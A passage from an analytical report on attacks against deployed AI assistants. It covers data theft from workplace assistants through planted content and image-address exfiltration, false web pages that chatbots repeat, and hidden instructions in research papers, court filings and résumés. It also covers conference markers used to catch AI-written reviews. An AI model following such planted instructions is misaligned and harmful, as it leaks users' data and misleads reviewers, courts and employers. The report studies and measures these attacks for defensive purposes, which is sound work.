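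Attackers can easily reach these assistants because organisations want outsiders to contact them. Customers send support tickets, suppliers send email and anyone can make a bank transfer. Earlier disclosures involved similar entry points. In August 2024, PromptArmor attacked Slack AI, the workplace chat service's assistant, through a message in a public Slack channel, though the attacker already had to belong to the workspace. In 2025, the security company Noma demonstrated two attacks. ForcedLeak targeted Salesforce's Agentforce through a sales enquiry form, and GeminiJack targeted Google's Gemini Enterprise through a shared document.

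The assistant's access rights determine how much an attacker can gain. None of these attacks required the assistant to open a file that the user couldn't. The Hacker News notes that the attacker in the Rovo case could reach only what the signed-in user could reach, but that is usually far more than the task requires. The university's assistant needs only a few policy pages to answer a question about parental leave, yet it can also open the lecturer's mail, her research files and her students' marks. Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from outside the organisation makes the model use information from inside it.

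Organisations may also give an assistant this access without much thought. Rovo is on by default for Atlassian's paid Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and it can connect to more than 50 other platforms. Administrators can block it for particular apps, but its search and chat remain available on a site as long as at least one Jira product there has Rovo enabled.

The route by which data leaves is often hard to recognise. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser requested an image and a trusted Microsoft service passed the request on, so the assistant itself didn't contact the attacker. Rovo could open web pages, and PromptArmor found that turning off its web search didn't block this route, because a separate tool for opening addresses stayed available. In the support-ticket demonstration, the AI tool wrote the data into the attacker's own ticket, so the data could leave by the same route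 the instructions had come in. At Bunq, the attack needed no hidden channel because the attacker aimed to mislead the customer on the screen.

An attack that steals data needs all three parts, so a vendor can stop it by blocking any one of them. Vendors often block just the exit that a researcher has reported, which is quick but leaves other exits open. Microsoft stopped EchoLeak from carrying data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in an image address, but about a year later SearchLeak did the same. Each attack used a different approved Microsoft service.

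### How much the demonstrations prove

A successful demonstration proves that a particular product could fail in a particular way on the day of the test. For most attacks in the table, this is beyond reasonable doubt because the vendor confirmed the flaw by repairing it. The evidence for PromptArmor's attack on Rovo is somewhat weaker because, according to The Hacker News, only PromptArmor has reported that it works with web search turned off. However, Atlassian accepts in its statement that untrusted content can carry a prompt injection into Rovo.

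The reports give much less information about how often an attack would succeed. They show that planted text can reach the context and that the assistant can comply, so neither probability in the earlier formula for harm is zero, but they don't show whether those probabilities are closer to 1% or 90%. The nearest thing to a rate in the Varonis reports is the remark that one click was "usually enough" to make Rovo retrieve and summarise sensitive data. A language model may respond differently to the same text each time, so a recorded success could have followed a single attempt or several hundred.

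Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so the published cases can't show what share of products resist attack. They also can't be used to rank vendors. Microsoft appears often in the table, possibly because many organisations use its products, which makes them attractive to researchers, and because it publishes notices about flaws in its cloud services.

Vendors have some choice about whether to list a flaw in the public catalogue. They can repair a flaw in a cloud service on their own servers, and customers may never need to know. Microsoft says in its SearchLeak notice that it issued the entry only for transparency, since users had nothing to do. The Hacker News looked for entries for the two Rovo flaws and found none. An institution could therefore find no entry for its assistant and wrongly conclude that researchers had never broken it.

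Most of the researchers who found these attacks have something to sell. Aim recommends its own product in its report as protection against attacks like EchoLeak, and Varonis invites readers of its reports to book a demonstration of its software. This is a reason to read the descriptions carefully, though not to doubt that the attacks worked, since vendors have confirmed most of them. PromptArmor calls its Rovo attack "zero-click", although the victim has to upload the attacker's file and ask Rovo to do something. Varonis introduces CoSnitch as a flaw that lets attackers take data from enterprises, although the affected product is the consumer version of Copilot.

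None of these reports identifies a victim. For Microsoft's products, the finder or the vendor also says it knows of no real attack. The two Rovo reports don't mention any real attacks, but The Hacker News cautions that this doesn't mean none took place. A thief using one of these methods would have had good reason to keep it quiet, and the victim might have seen only an ordinary answer.

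## False pages planted on the web and the answers of live assistants

The attacks on Copilot and Rovo relied on flaws that a vendor could repair. An assistant that searches the open web can repeat a false page without any such flaw, because it is built to find pages and summarise them. Researchers and journalists have tested this on live assistants by publishing false pages. A network of pro-Russian sites may be trying the same thing on a much larger scale, though researchers disagree about how well it works.

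### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*.

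Anyone who read the preprints would have noticed that they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström adds that the lead author's university and its city don't exist, that the methods section describes the whole paper as made up, and that the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

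By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms alone, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

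She designed the experiment to show how training data works, but live search may explain at least some of the answers. At most a few months passed between the first posts and the April answers, and developers usually need longer to collect text, train a model and release it.

Three researchers in India also cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted their paper in March 2026, after the hoax was exposed, as *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* also recounts. The retraction harmed the researchers, but it isn't clear that an AI assistant led them to the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots.

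### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website calling himself a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

Google later amended its spam policy to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. Sites that break the rule may fall in the search rankings or disappear from them, according to ForkLog, a technology news site. In a BBC follow-up published in May, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Google called the change a clarification of rules it already enforced. The BBC also found evidence that people were still using the same techniques, though this evidence doesn't show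 how often they still worked.

Neither the hot-dog article nor bixonimania provides a success rate. Each test involved one subject, and the published accounts don't report how many questions the testers asked or how many answers were wrong. As with the attacks on workplace products, failed tests rarely become public.

The tests also lack a baseline, a record of what the assistants would have answered without the planted pages. This hardly matters for Germain's test, since no chatbot would have called him a hot-dog champion by chance. It matters more for bixonimania, because a chatbot asked about a plausible-sounding disease may invent a description even if no page mentions it, particularly if the question already brings up blue light.

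### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material. Researchers first used the term for search engines, which may fill the gap with poor or manipulative pages. The effect can be stronger with an AI assistant, because a person might notice that the search results are all obscure blogs, but an assistant turns the same blogs into a confident paragraph.

An invented subject is the extreme case because every page about it is false. The retriever has no accurate page to fetch, and the model learned nothing in training that would contradict the false ones. By contrast, laboratory attacks became much less successful when researchers added more true passages to the collection.

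Invented subjects are also convenient for researchers because they are unlikely to harm anyone, and because any made-up detail an assistant repeats almost certainly came from the planted page. As a result, most of the field evidence comes from the conditions that favour the attacker most.

### Field studies with many questions

Two studies published in October 2026 avoid the main weaknesses of the single tests. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 subjects, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on them, except where a subject was an existing idea under a new name, and then published one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. For example, one page claimed that small aircraft at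 the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and the researchers asked the assistants why so many of them were red.

The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers. Success depended heavily on where the researchers had put it:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new website, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
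| A new website, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pages tied to a recent event did best, and those that supported a conspiracy theory did worst, possibly because the loaded questions made the models more careful. Statistics, citations and a summary made no detectable difference, though marketers often recommend adding them to a page so that AI assistants will cite it. Only ten pages lacked these features, so the study could have missed a small effect.

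The 31% includes answers that only listed the page as a source and answers that cast doubt on it. Of the 149 answers that used the planted content, 40 contained a warning. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the false material without one.

Asking sceptical questions gave users little protection. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Among answers that used the page's content, 41% of those to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. Guerra and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the three assistants, although the table shows large differences for particular kinds of website.

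All the questions contained the invented term or claim. The study assumes that someone has already introduced the user to the idea, for example by praising a fictitious supplement in a parents' forum. The 31% success rate therefore applies only once a user asks about the subject, and an attacker would still have to get people to ask.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten live services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants. They first collected more than 17,000 citations to find out which websites each service relied on. Many were sites where the public can post. The team tried to open accounts and publish on 22 such platforms, and faced only low or moderate obstacles to doing both on 15 of them.

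They then invented ten harmless everyday topics, such as products and places, and published three posts about each on sites that the services often cited. Over the next week they collected 2,100 answers. The services cited a planted post in 32.4% of them and repeated one of its distinctive details in 28.8%. Planted material on nine of the ten topics appeared in answers from at least one service. They had checked before publishing that the services had nothing substantial on such topics, so the planted posts almost certainly account for the repeated details.

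An earlier experiment by the same team included a harder case, a real debate about technology that people had already discussed widely online. The researchers compared it with an invented concept and an invented product:

| Topic | Services that cited a planted post | Answers citing a post, after a service's first citation | Answers repeating a distinctive detail, after a service's first citation |
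|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited a post and, for the other services, the days before their first citation. Over the full week, across all three topics combined, the rates were only 17.5% and 7.5%.

The low figures for the existing debate are consistent with the idea that other pages protect against a planted one, but assistants repeated details about the invented product almost as rarely, even though nobody else had written about it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the three topics prompted different kinds of questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competing pages from that of the question. Trying to change answers on a well-covered subject would test this better, but it would mean publishing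 falsehoods about something people look up.

The choice of website also mattered. In all five comparisons of matching articles, the one on a frequently cited site appeared first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week. Germain needed only one article on his own site. That site may have had a standing with search engines that a new blog lacks, which would also fit the other study's results for older websites.

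The researchers deleted all the posts after eleven days. Citations fell, but some services were still citing the deleted pages four days later.

Attackers can also pay a firm to plant false pages for them. The team paid $14 to a firm that promises clients more visibility in AI answers and asked it to promote an invented medical imaging technique. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes. Within the next hour, Doubao, an assistant made by ByteDance, cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

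Six of the ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, acknowledged the team's report and indicated they would consider its recommendations. The measurements date from March and April 2026, before the BBC's follow-up on Google's policy, so they can't show whether the policy has helped.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI answers on real subjects is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. When it first attracted wide attention, it had about 150 sites, which only republished content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

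In a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots instead of human readers. According to the AI Incident Database, the audit covered 15 false stories, and the chatbots repeated them in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

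A few months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim.

NewsGuard has since published a further test, in NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025).

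| Audit | Material tested | Chatbots | Answers that repeated a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories | 10 | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | 30 prompts | 10 | 20% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the gap. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit, used three prompts for each story. One asked about the story neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one came from a supposed propagandist who wanted help spreading it. The percentages from March 2025 are consistent with 450 answers, which would be three prompts for each story on each chatbot. If NewsGuard used the same three styles again, a third of its answers were to the propagandist's requests, which few employees would make. The Harvard study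 used only neutral questions, which asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

The two sides also disagree about how to score answers. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its scoring rules, and that it grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. Their own, simpler scoring recorded only whether an answer confirmed the false claim.

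The average was low, but results differed widely between products. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda sites, in just over a quarter of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Gemini, however, gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It must have found those claims elsewhere, used a Pravda page without linking to it or made an error. Because a chatbot can pick up a Russian claim from many places, neither the 5% nor NewsGuard's 33% measures the network's influence. Both audits also lack a baseline from before the network began publishing.

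Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids. None of their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced a link to a Pravda site. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrower questions, including five that closely followed stories found only on Pravda sites. The researchers also argue that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other outlets cover it, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

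This argument about the network's intentions is reasonable, but it is less reassuring about the risk. A site that republishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not its operators intend it to, and the field studies show that someone can also fill one on purpose. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate flooding as two causes of the same failure. The distinction matters little to a ministry whose assistant cites a false story about a foreign official.

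In December 2025, NewsGuard itself adopted part of the data-void explanation. It estimated that the network had published an average of 18,000 articles about each of its false claims, filling the gap where better information should be. That estimate looks too high. It is close to the network's 3.6 million articles a year divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, but that calculation would give the right average only if every article repeated one of those claims. In the same announcement, NewsGuard presented its own data, which it sells, as the remedy.

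The lower rate in December doesn't prove that chatbots had improved, because the prompts were different. A writer at UTS (2025), an Australian university, retried some of the original prompts in November 2025. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories as false and linked to fact-checkers, but the writer calls the test anecdotal.

The newest evidence comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which reports that Common Crawl, a web archive many developers use for training, contains material from the Pravda network. In some cases, researchers got a major open model to reproduce propaganda from the archive almost word for word. So at least some propaganda has got into a model, which the Harvard study wasn't designed to detect. But a model that can recite a text when prompted may still reject the text's claims when asked an ordinary question. DFRLab also cites the 250-document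 experiment as a sign of how few poisoned documents are needed, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not to repeat false claims.

### Institutions whose assistants search the web

An institution's risk depends largely on what its staff ask. Suppose the university lets its assistant search the web. If the lecturer asks about the legal minimum for parental leave, the search will find pages from the government, unions and law firms, and one false page is unlikely to change the answer. If she asks whether a small insurer mentioned in the benefits guide is reliable, the search may find only a handful of pages, and the insurer could have written or paid for all of them. A hospital may have the same problem with a new supplement, and a city council with a rumour in the first hours after an accident.

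People ask many of these questions because somebody else has raised the subject. An attacker could email a purchasing officer about an unknown supplier and expect the officer to ask an assistant about it. The planted pages would then seem to confirm the email independently.

The field studies give little reason to rely on staff to ask more sceptical questions. The operator has better options, such as limiting searches on medical, legal or financial questions to a list of approved sites. The assistant would then miss some useful new pages, and the operator would have to choose the list carefully, because the services Liu and colleagues tested relied heavily on well-known sites where anyone can post. The assistant could also tell users when an answer rests on a single recent page. Guerra and colleagues favour such warnings for claims with little support, but note that an honest page on a niche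 subject can look much like a planted one.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies and news organisations publish reliable material on neglected subjects before unreliable sources fill the gap. A university could do the same for its own fees, deadlines and contact details, which few others write about. If a false page appears anyway, the university should keep checking assistants' answers after the page is gone, since some may go on citing it for days.

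## Hidden instructions in papers, court filings and job applications

People who submit documents to an institution can reach its AI assistant more easily than people who publish false web pages, which the assistant has to find. Conferences, courts and employers have to read the papers, filings and applications they receive, and if staff use an assistant to read them, the submitter's text goes straight into the assistant's context. Submitters also have an obvious motive, because the institution is about to judge them. Authors, litigants and job applicants have all hidden text for AI readers, but the best evidence that such text works on real users comes from a conference whose own organisers hid it.

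### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public repository for papers. They used white or microscopic type to tell any AI model reviewing the paper to recommend it. Conferences and journals rely on other researchers, usually unpaid, to review submissions, and some reviewers have a chatbot do the work even where the rules forbid it.

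Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts, one more than Nikkei had. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline of the review, including the trivial faults it might mention. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

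Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites and describes the 18 on arXiv as a lower bound. An author could hide text in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. These authors apparently forgot to remove it, and arXiv keeps old versions and lets anyone download the source files.

Some authors defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. One compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, in an interview with Nil Mamano for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejects this defense, arguing that offering a reviewer a bribe is also misconduct, even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. Lin adds that a genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author.

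The author in Mamano's interview, whose paper a conference had rejected over its hidden text, later accepted the idea of a neutral instruction, but pointed out that an obvious one, such as a request for a recipe, would warn the reviewer. A good trap therefore needs an instruction that doesn't benefit the author and produces text the reviewer won't notice. ICML allows hidden text meant only for detection, and used some itself in 2026.

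### Effects on review scores

In laboratory tests, hidden requests for praise can change an AI-written review completely. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, ICLR. Each model saw every paper with no added text, with a short request for high scores, and with a short request for low ones. These are the shares of ratings on the "accept" side of the scale for six of the models:

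| Model | No added text | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Forty-three percent of the human reviewers' ratings were on the "accept" side. Even though Keuper had told the models that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions, several rated papers so highly without any added text that a request for praise could change little. The last column therefore better shows how much control the text had. An author would have gained a great deal from adding such a request if the reviewer used GPT-5 mini, and almost nothing if the reviewer used Mistral Medium.

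Llama and DeepSeek hardly reacted to the hidden instructions, but they were also poor at the task. More than half of their ratings weren't options on the conference's form. Keuper speculates that a model's skill at following instructions precisely may make it easier to manipulate.

Keuper placed the request in the text given to the models, so these rates apply only when the request reaches a model's context. In a separate test with PDF files, ChatGPT's website read the hidden text and Gemini's did not, apparently because Gemini worked from an image of the page. The same paper could therefore influence one reviewer's chatbot but not another's.

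The effect of hidden text also depends on what the reviewer asks for. In Lin's own trial, it had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism, although Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that a fixed text raised scores, and that a text refined by repeated trials on a stand-in reviewer raised them more reliably.

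Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything, in ways that software searching for invisible text would miss. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI-written manuscripts reporting no real experiments received some favourable assessments.

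None of these experiments shows that any of the 18 papers received a better review. The hidden instructions could have worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and submitted its output. ICML's organisers found a lower bound on how often reviewers did this.

### The ICML 2026 markers

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Policy A banned any use. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish the wording of a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

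The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission for any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. A person looking at the page would not see the instruction, and the phrases were harmless. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, written by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Someone checked each case by hand, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of those people's reviews.

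The heaviest penalty was the rejection of papers. ICML requires a designated author, called a reciprocal reviewer, to review other people's work in return for having a paper considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for a total of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, and the organisers rejected those papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

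With penalties this severe, the organisers had to be sure that a marked review was not a coincidence. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives this many possible pairs:

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

If a reviewer working alone happens to use ten phrases from the list, those phrases form 45 pairs. The chance that one of those pairs is the one hidden in the paper is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about three in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000.

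Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), a team that included Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, described the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. The organisers choose the phrases at random, without regard to what the reviewer writes, so no human writing style raises the chance of a false match. Ordinary AI-text detectors look for a style of writing, so they may repeatedly accuse someone who naturally writes that way. Rao and colleagues applied their test to more than 10,000 reviews without a false alarm.

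Their best marker, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews in their tests. Over 94% of marked reviews kept the marker after another model paraphrased them. Lin quotes the 98.6% as evidence that hidden instructions are highly effective, but it supports that claim only for inserting a citation, which a model may do more readily than change its verdict on a paper.

### What 795 marked reviews imply

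The number of marked reviews is the product of three quantities:

marked reviews = E × c × s

E is the number of reviews for which someone gave the PDF to a model, c is the share of those in which the model included the phrases, and s is the share of those in which the phrases survived into the submitted review. If c is 80%, as in the organisers' tests, and every reviewer pasted the output back unedited, so that s is 100%, then

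E = 795 / 0.8 ≈ 994

On these assumptions, about 199 reviewers' reports would have escaped detection because the model ignored the instruction. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the marked drafts lost a phrase in editing, E would be about 1,988. If the models complied 95% of the time and nobody edited anything, E would be about 837. The organisers could count only the product of the three quantities, and many combinations give 795.

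Even E would leave out some people who used AI. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to expand rough notes, without giving it the PDF, never exposed it to the hidden text. Others may have found and removed the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues say the method was easy to get around and publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it may have caught only the most careless users.

The success rate in real use can't be calculated either. It would be 795 divided by E, but estimating E from the published figures requires assuming a success rate. The estimate of 994 assumes the 80% rate from the organisers' tests, so dividing 795 by 994 only returns that 80%.

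The nearest separate estimate of AI use comes from another conference. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, judged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 to be fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR had different rules from ICML, and Pangram's method relies on the text of the reviews rather than on hidden markers. ICML's 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, and the organisers haven't said how many fell under Policy A. The gap between 21% and 1% could mean that the markers missed many AI-generated reviews, that most people who promised not to use AI kept their word, or both.

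Still, the count is stronger evidence than a laboratory rate in one respect, because it comes from real use. In 795 cases, a person using an assistant of their own choice submitted text that a third party had planted through a document. These people were machine learning researchers, who should know more about such risks than the staff of most hospitals or courts. Their failure to notice suggests that there are limits to how far an institution can rely on staff to check what an assistant writes.

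The instruction was easier to follow than those in most attacks, though. It fitted the task, involved nothing harmful and was designed to go unnoticed by the reviewer. A request to send files to a stranger would presumably fail more often. A request for a better score falls between the two, and Keuper's results suggest that many models from 2025 would have complied.

### NeurIPS repeats the method

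NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because that would breach confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Several reviewers found the instructions and complained (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

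Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but reversed his decision after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they have told everyone who reported the text not to penalise the paper.

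Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She objected that the method puts too much blame on reviewers and does not solve the larger problems of peer review.

Shah, who had shared the method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for using them at ICML. He said people were tired of colleagues who copied AI reviews without any effort. His reply is a better answer to doubts about the method's effectiveness than to Auer's objection, since a popular policy can still lead a reviewer to reject an innocent author's paper.

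The method could also flag reviews written by people. The example marker phrases in The Transmitter are stock expressions that a human reviewer might well use, and Atito says she saw the same prompt in every paper. If NeurIPS hid the same phrases in every paper, it would lack the protection against false alarms that ICML got from drawing a new pair for each paper. Atito may have meant only that the surrounding wording was the same. The organisers declined to discuss details because doing so would make the method less effective.

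NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of marked reviews as of early December 2026. It is also trying a more permissive approach in a separate experiment, which randomly assigns volunteers' papers to an ordinary review, a review with access to a language model, or a review with a model and more guidance on using it. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, assess them without knowing which type each one is. The conference's track for evaluations and datasets is not part of the experiment and bans any use of language models in reviewing, according to NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026).

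### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

On 6 August 2026 a Connecticut Superior Court judge penalised a litigant for hiding instructions to AI systems in court filings. Lawyers at two firms say it appears to be the first such sanction in the United States. Berman quotes the order at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*.

Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, put tiny white text in a filing. The text instructed any AI model reading it to agree with the filing, treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error and correct it in Elliott's favour.

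A person discovered the text. Two of Elliott's filings seemed to have more white space than the others, according to a court notice quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) says that the judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed this himself while reading the filings on paper.

According to the order, as Berman quotes it, nobody at the court reviews filings with AI, so the hidden text affected no decision. Spader does use AI for other work. For this decision, he had Google's Gemini translate a foreign judgment and checked his authorities with the AI features in Westlaw, a legal database.

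Elliott's attempt therefore failed and did not harm the other side. It isn't clear that the hidden text would have worked on an assistant anyway. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one informal test of one product, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the text did fail to control the ruling in this test.

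Elliott told the court that the instructions were an "audit" to find out whether AI was reading the filings. Spader didn't believe this, partly because Elliott kept hiding text, including jokes and a link to a video, after a warning. Spader compared the instructions to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut's new court rule on AI covers unreliable output, such as invented citations, but doesn't mention manipulated input, so Spader relied on the duty of candour and the court's general authority over its proceedings.

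He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but let the case continue. Elliott must now file on paper, where a scanner can't pick up white text. But Elliott told 404 Media that light-grey text might still be readable after a clerk scans the page.

Spader also cited a Brazilian decision of 12 May 2026 about hidden text aimed at the court's own AI system. According to Bush and Gray, the court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline. The law firm Alston & Bird says the court's AI tool caught the hidden text. Both attempts became public because they failed, and hidden text that skewed a summary unnoticed might never be reported.

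Spader warned lawyers of the same risk in documents from the other side, such as witness statements and expert reports, which they may give to their own assistants. Most of these documents never reach a judge, and a lawyer who receives a misleading summary has little reason to suspect it.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have tried hiding instructions far more often than authors or litigants, and their attempts have been counted better. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruitment software. Their detector looked for text that people couldn't see, then asked a language model whether it was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

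Over 90% of these contained no instructions. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Such text works more like a poisoned document than an injected order, because it gives the software false or inflated facts to match. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions for a model. Hidden keywords also predate today's chatbots, and the earliest examples in the data are from 2019.

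In the set that goes back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. In the other set, where they could estimate totals, the number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because the number of applications grew.

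They call their 1% a lower bound, which is doubtful. In their manual checks, about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, for example because a template contained decorative text in the background colour. On the 62,029 résumés that they also ran through a second detector, the first raised an estimated 110 false alarms but missed only 41 genuine cases that the second found. Both detectors may have missed other cases, but these checks are as consistent with a true figure slightly below 1% as with one above it.

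Employers' and applicants' own figures vary much more. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) gives estimates from the hiring platform Greenhouse and the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. Fortune (2025) reports a Greenhouse survey.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés flagged for hidden text, 2019 to 2025 | About 1% |
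| Greenhouse, in The Star | Résumés containing a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
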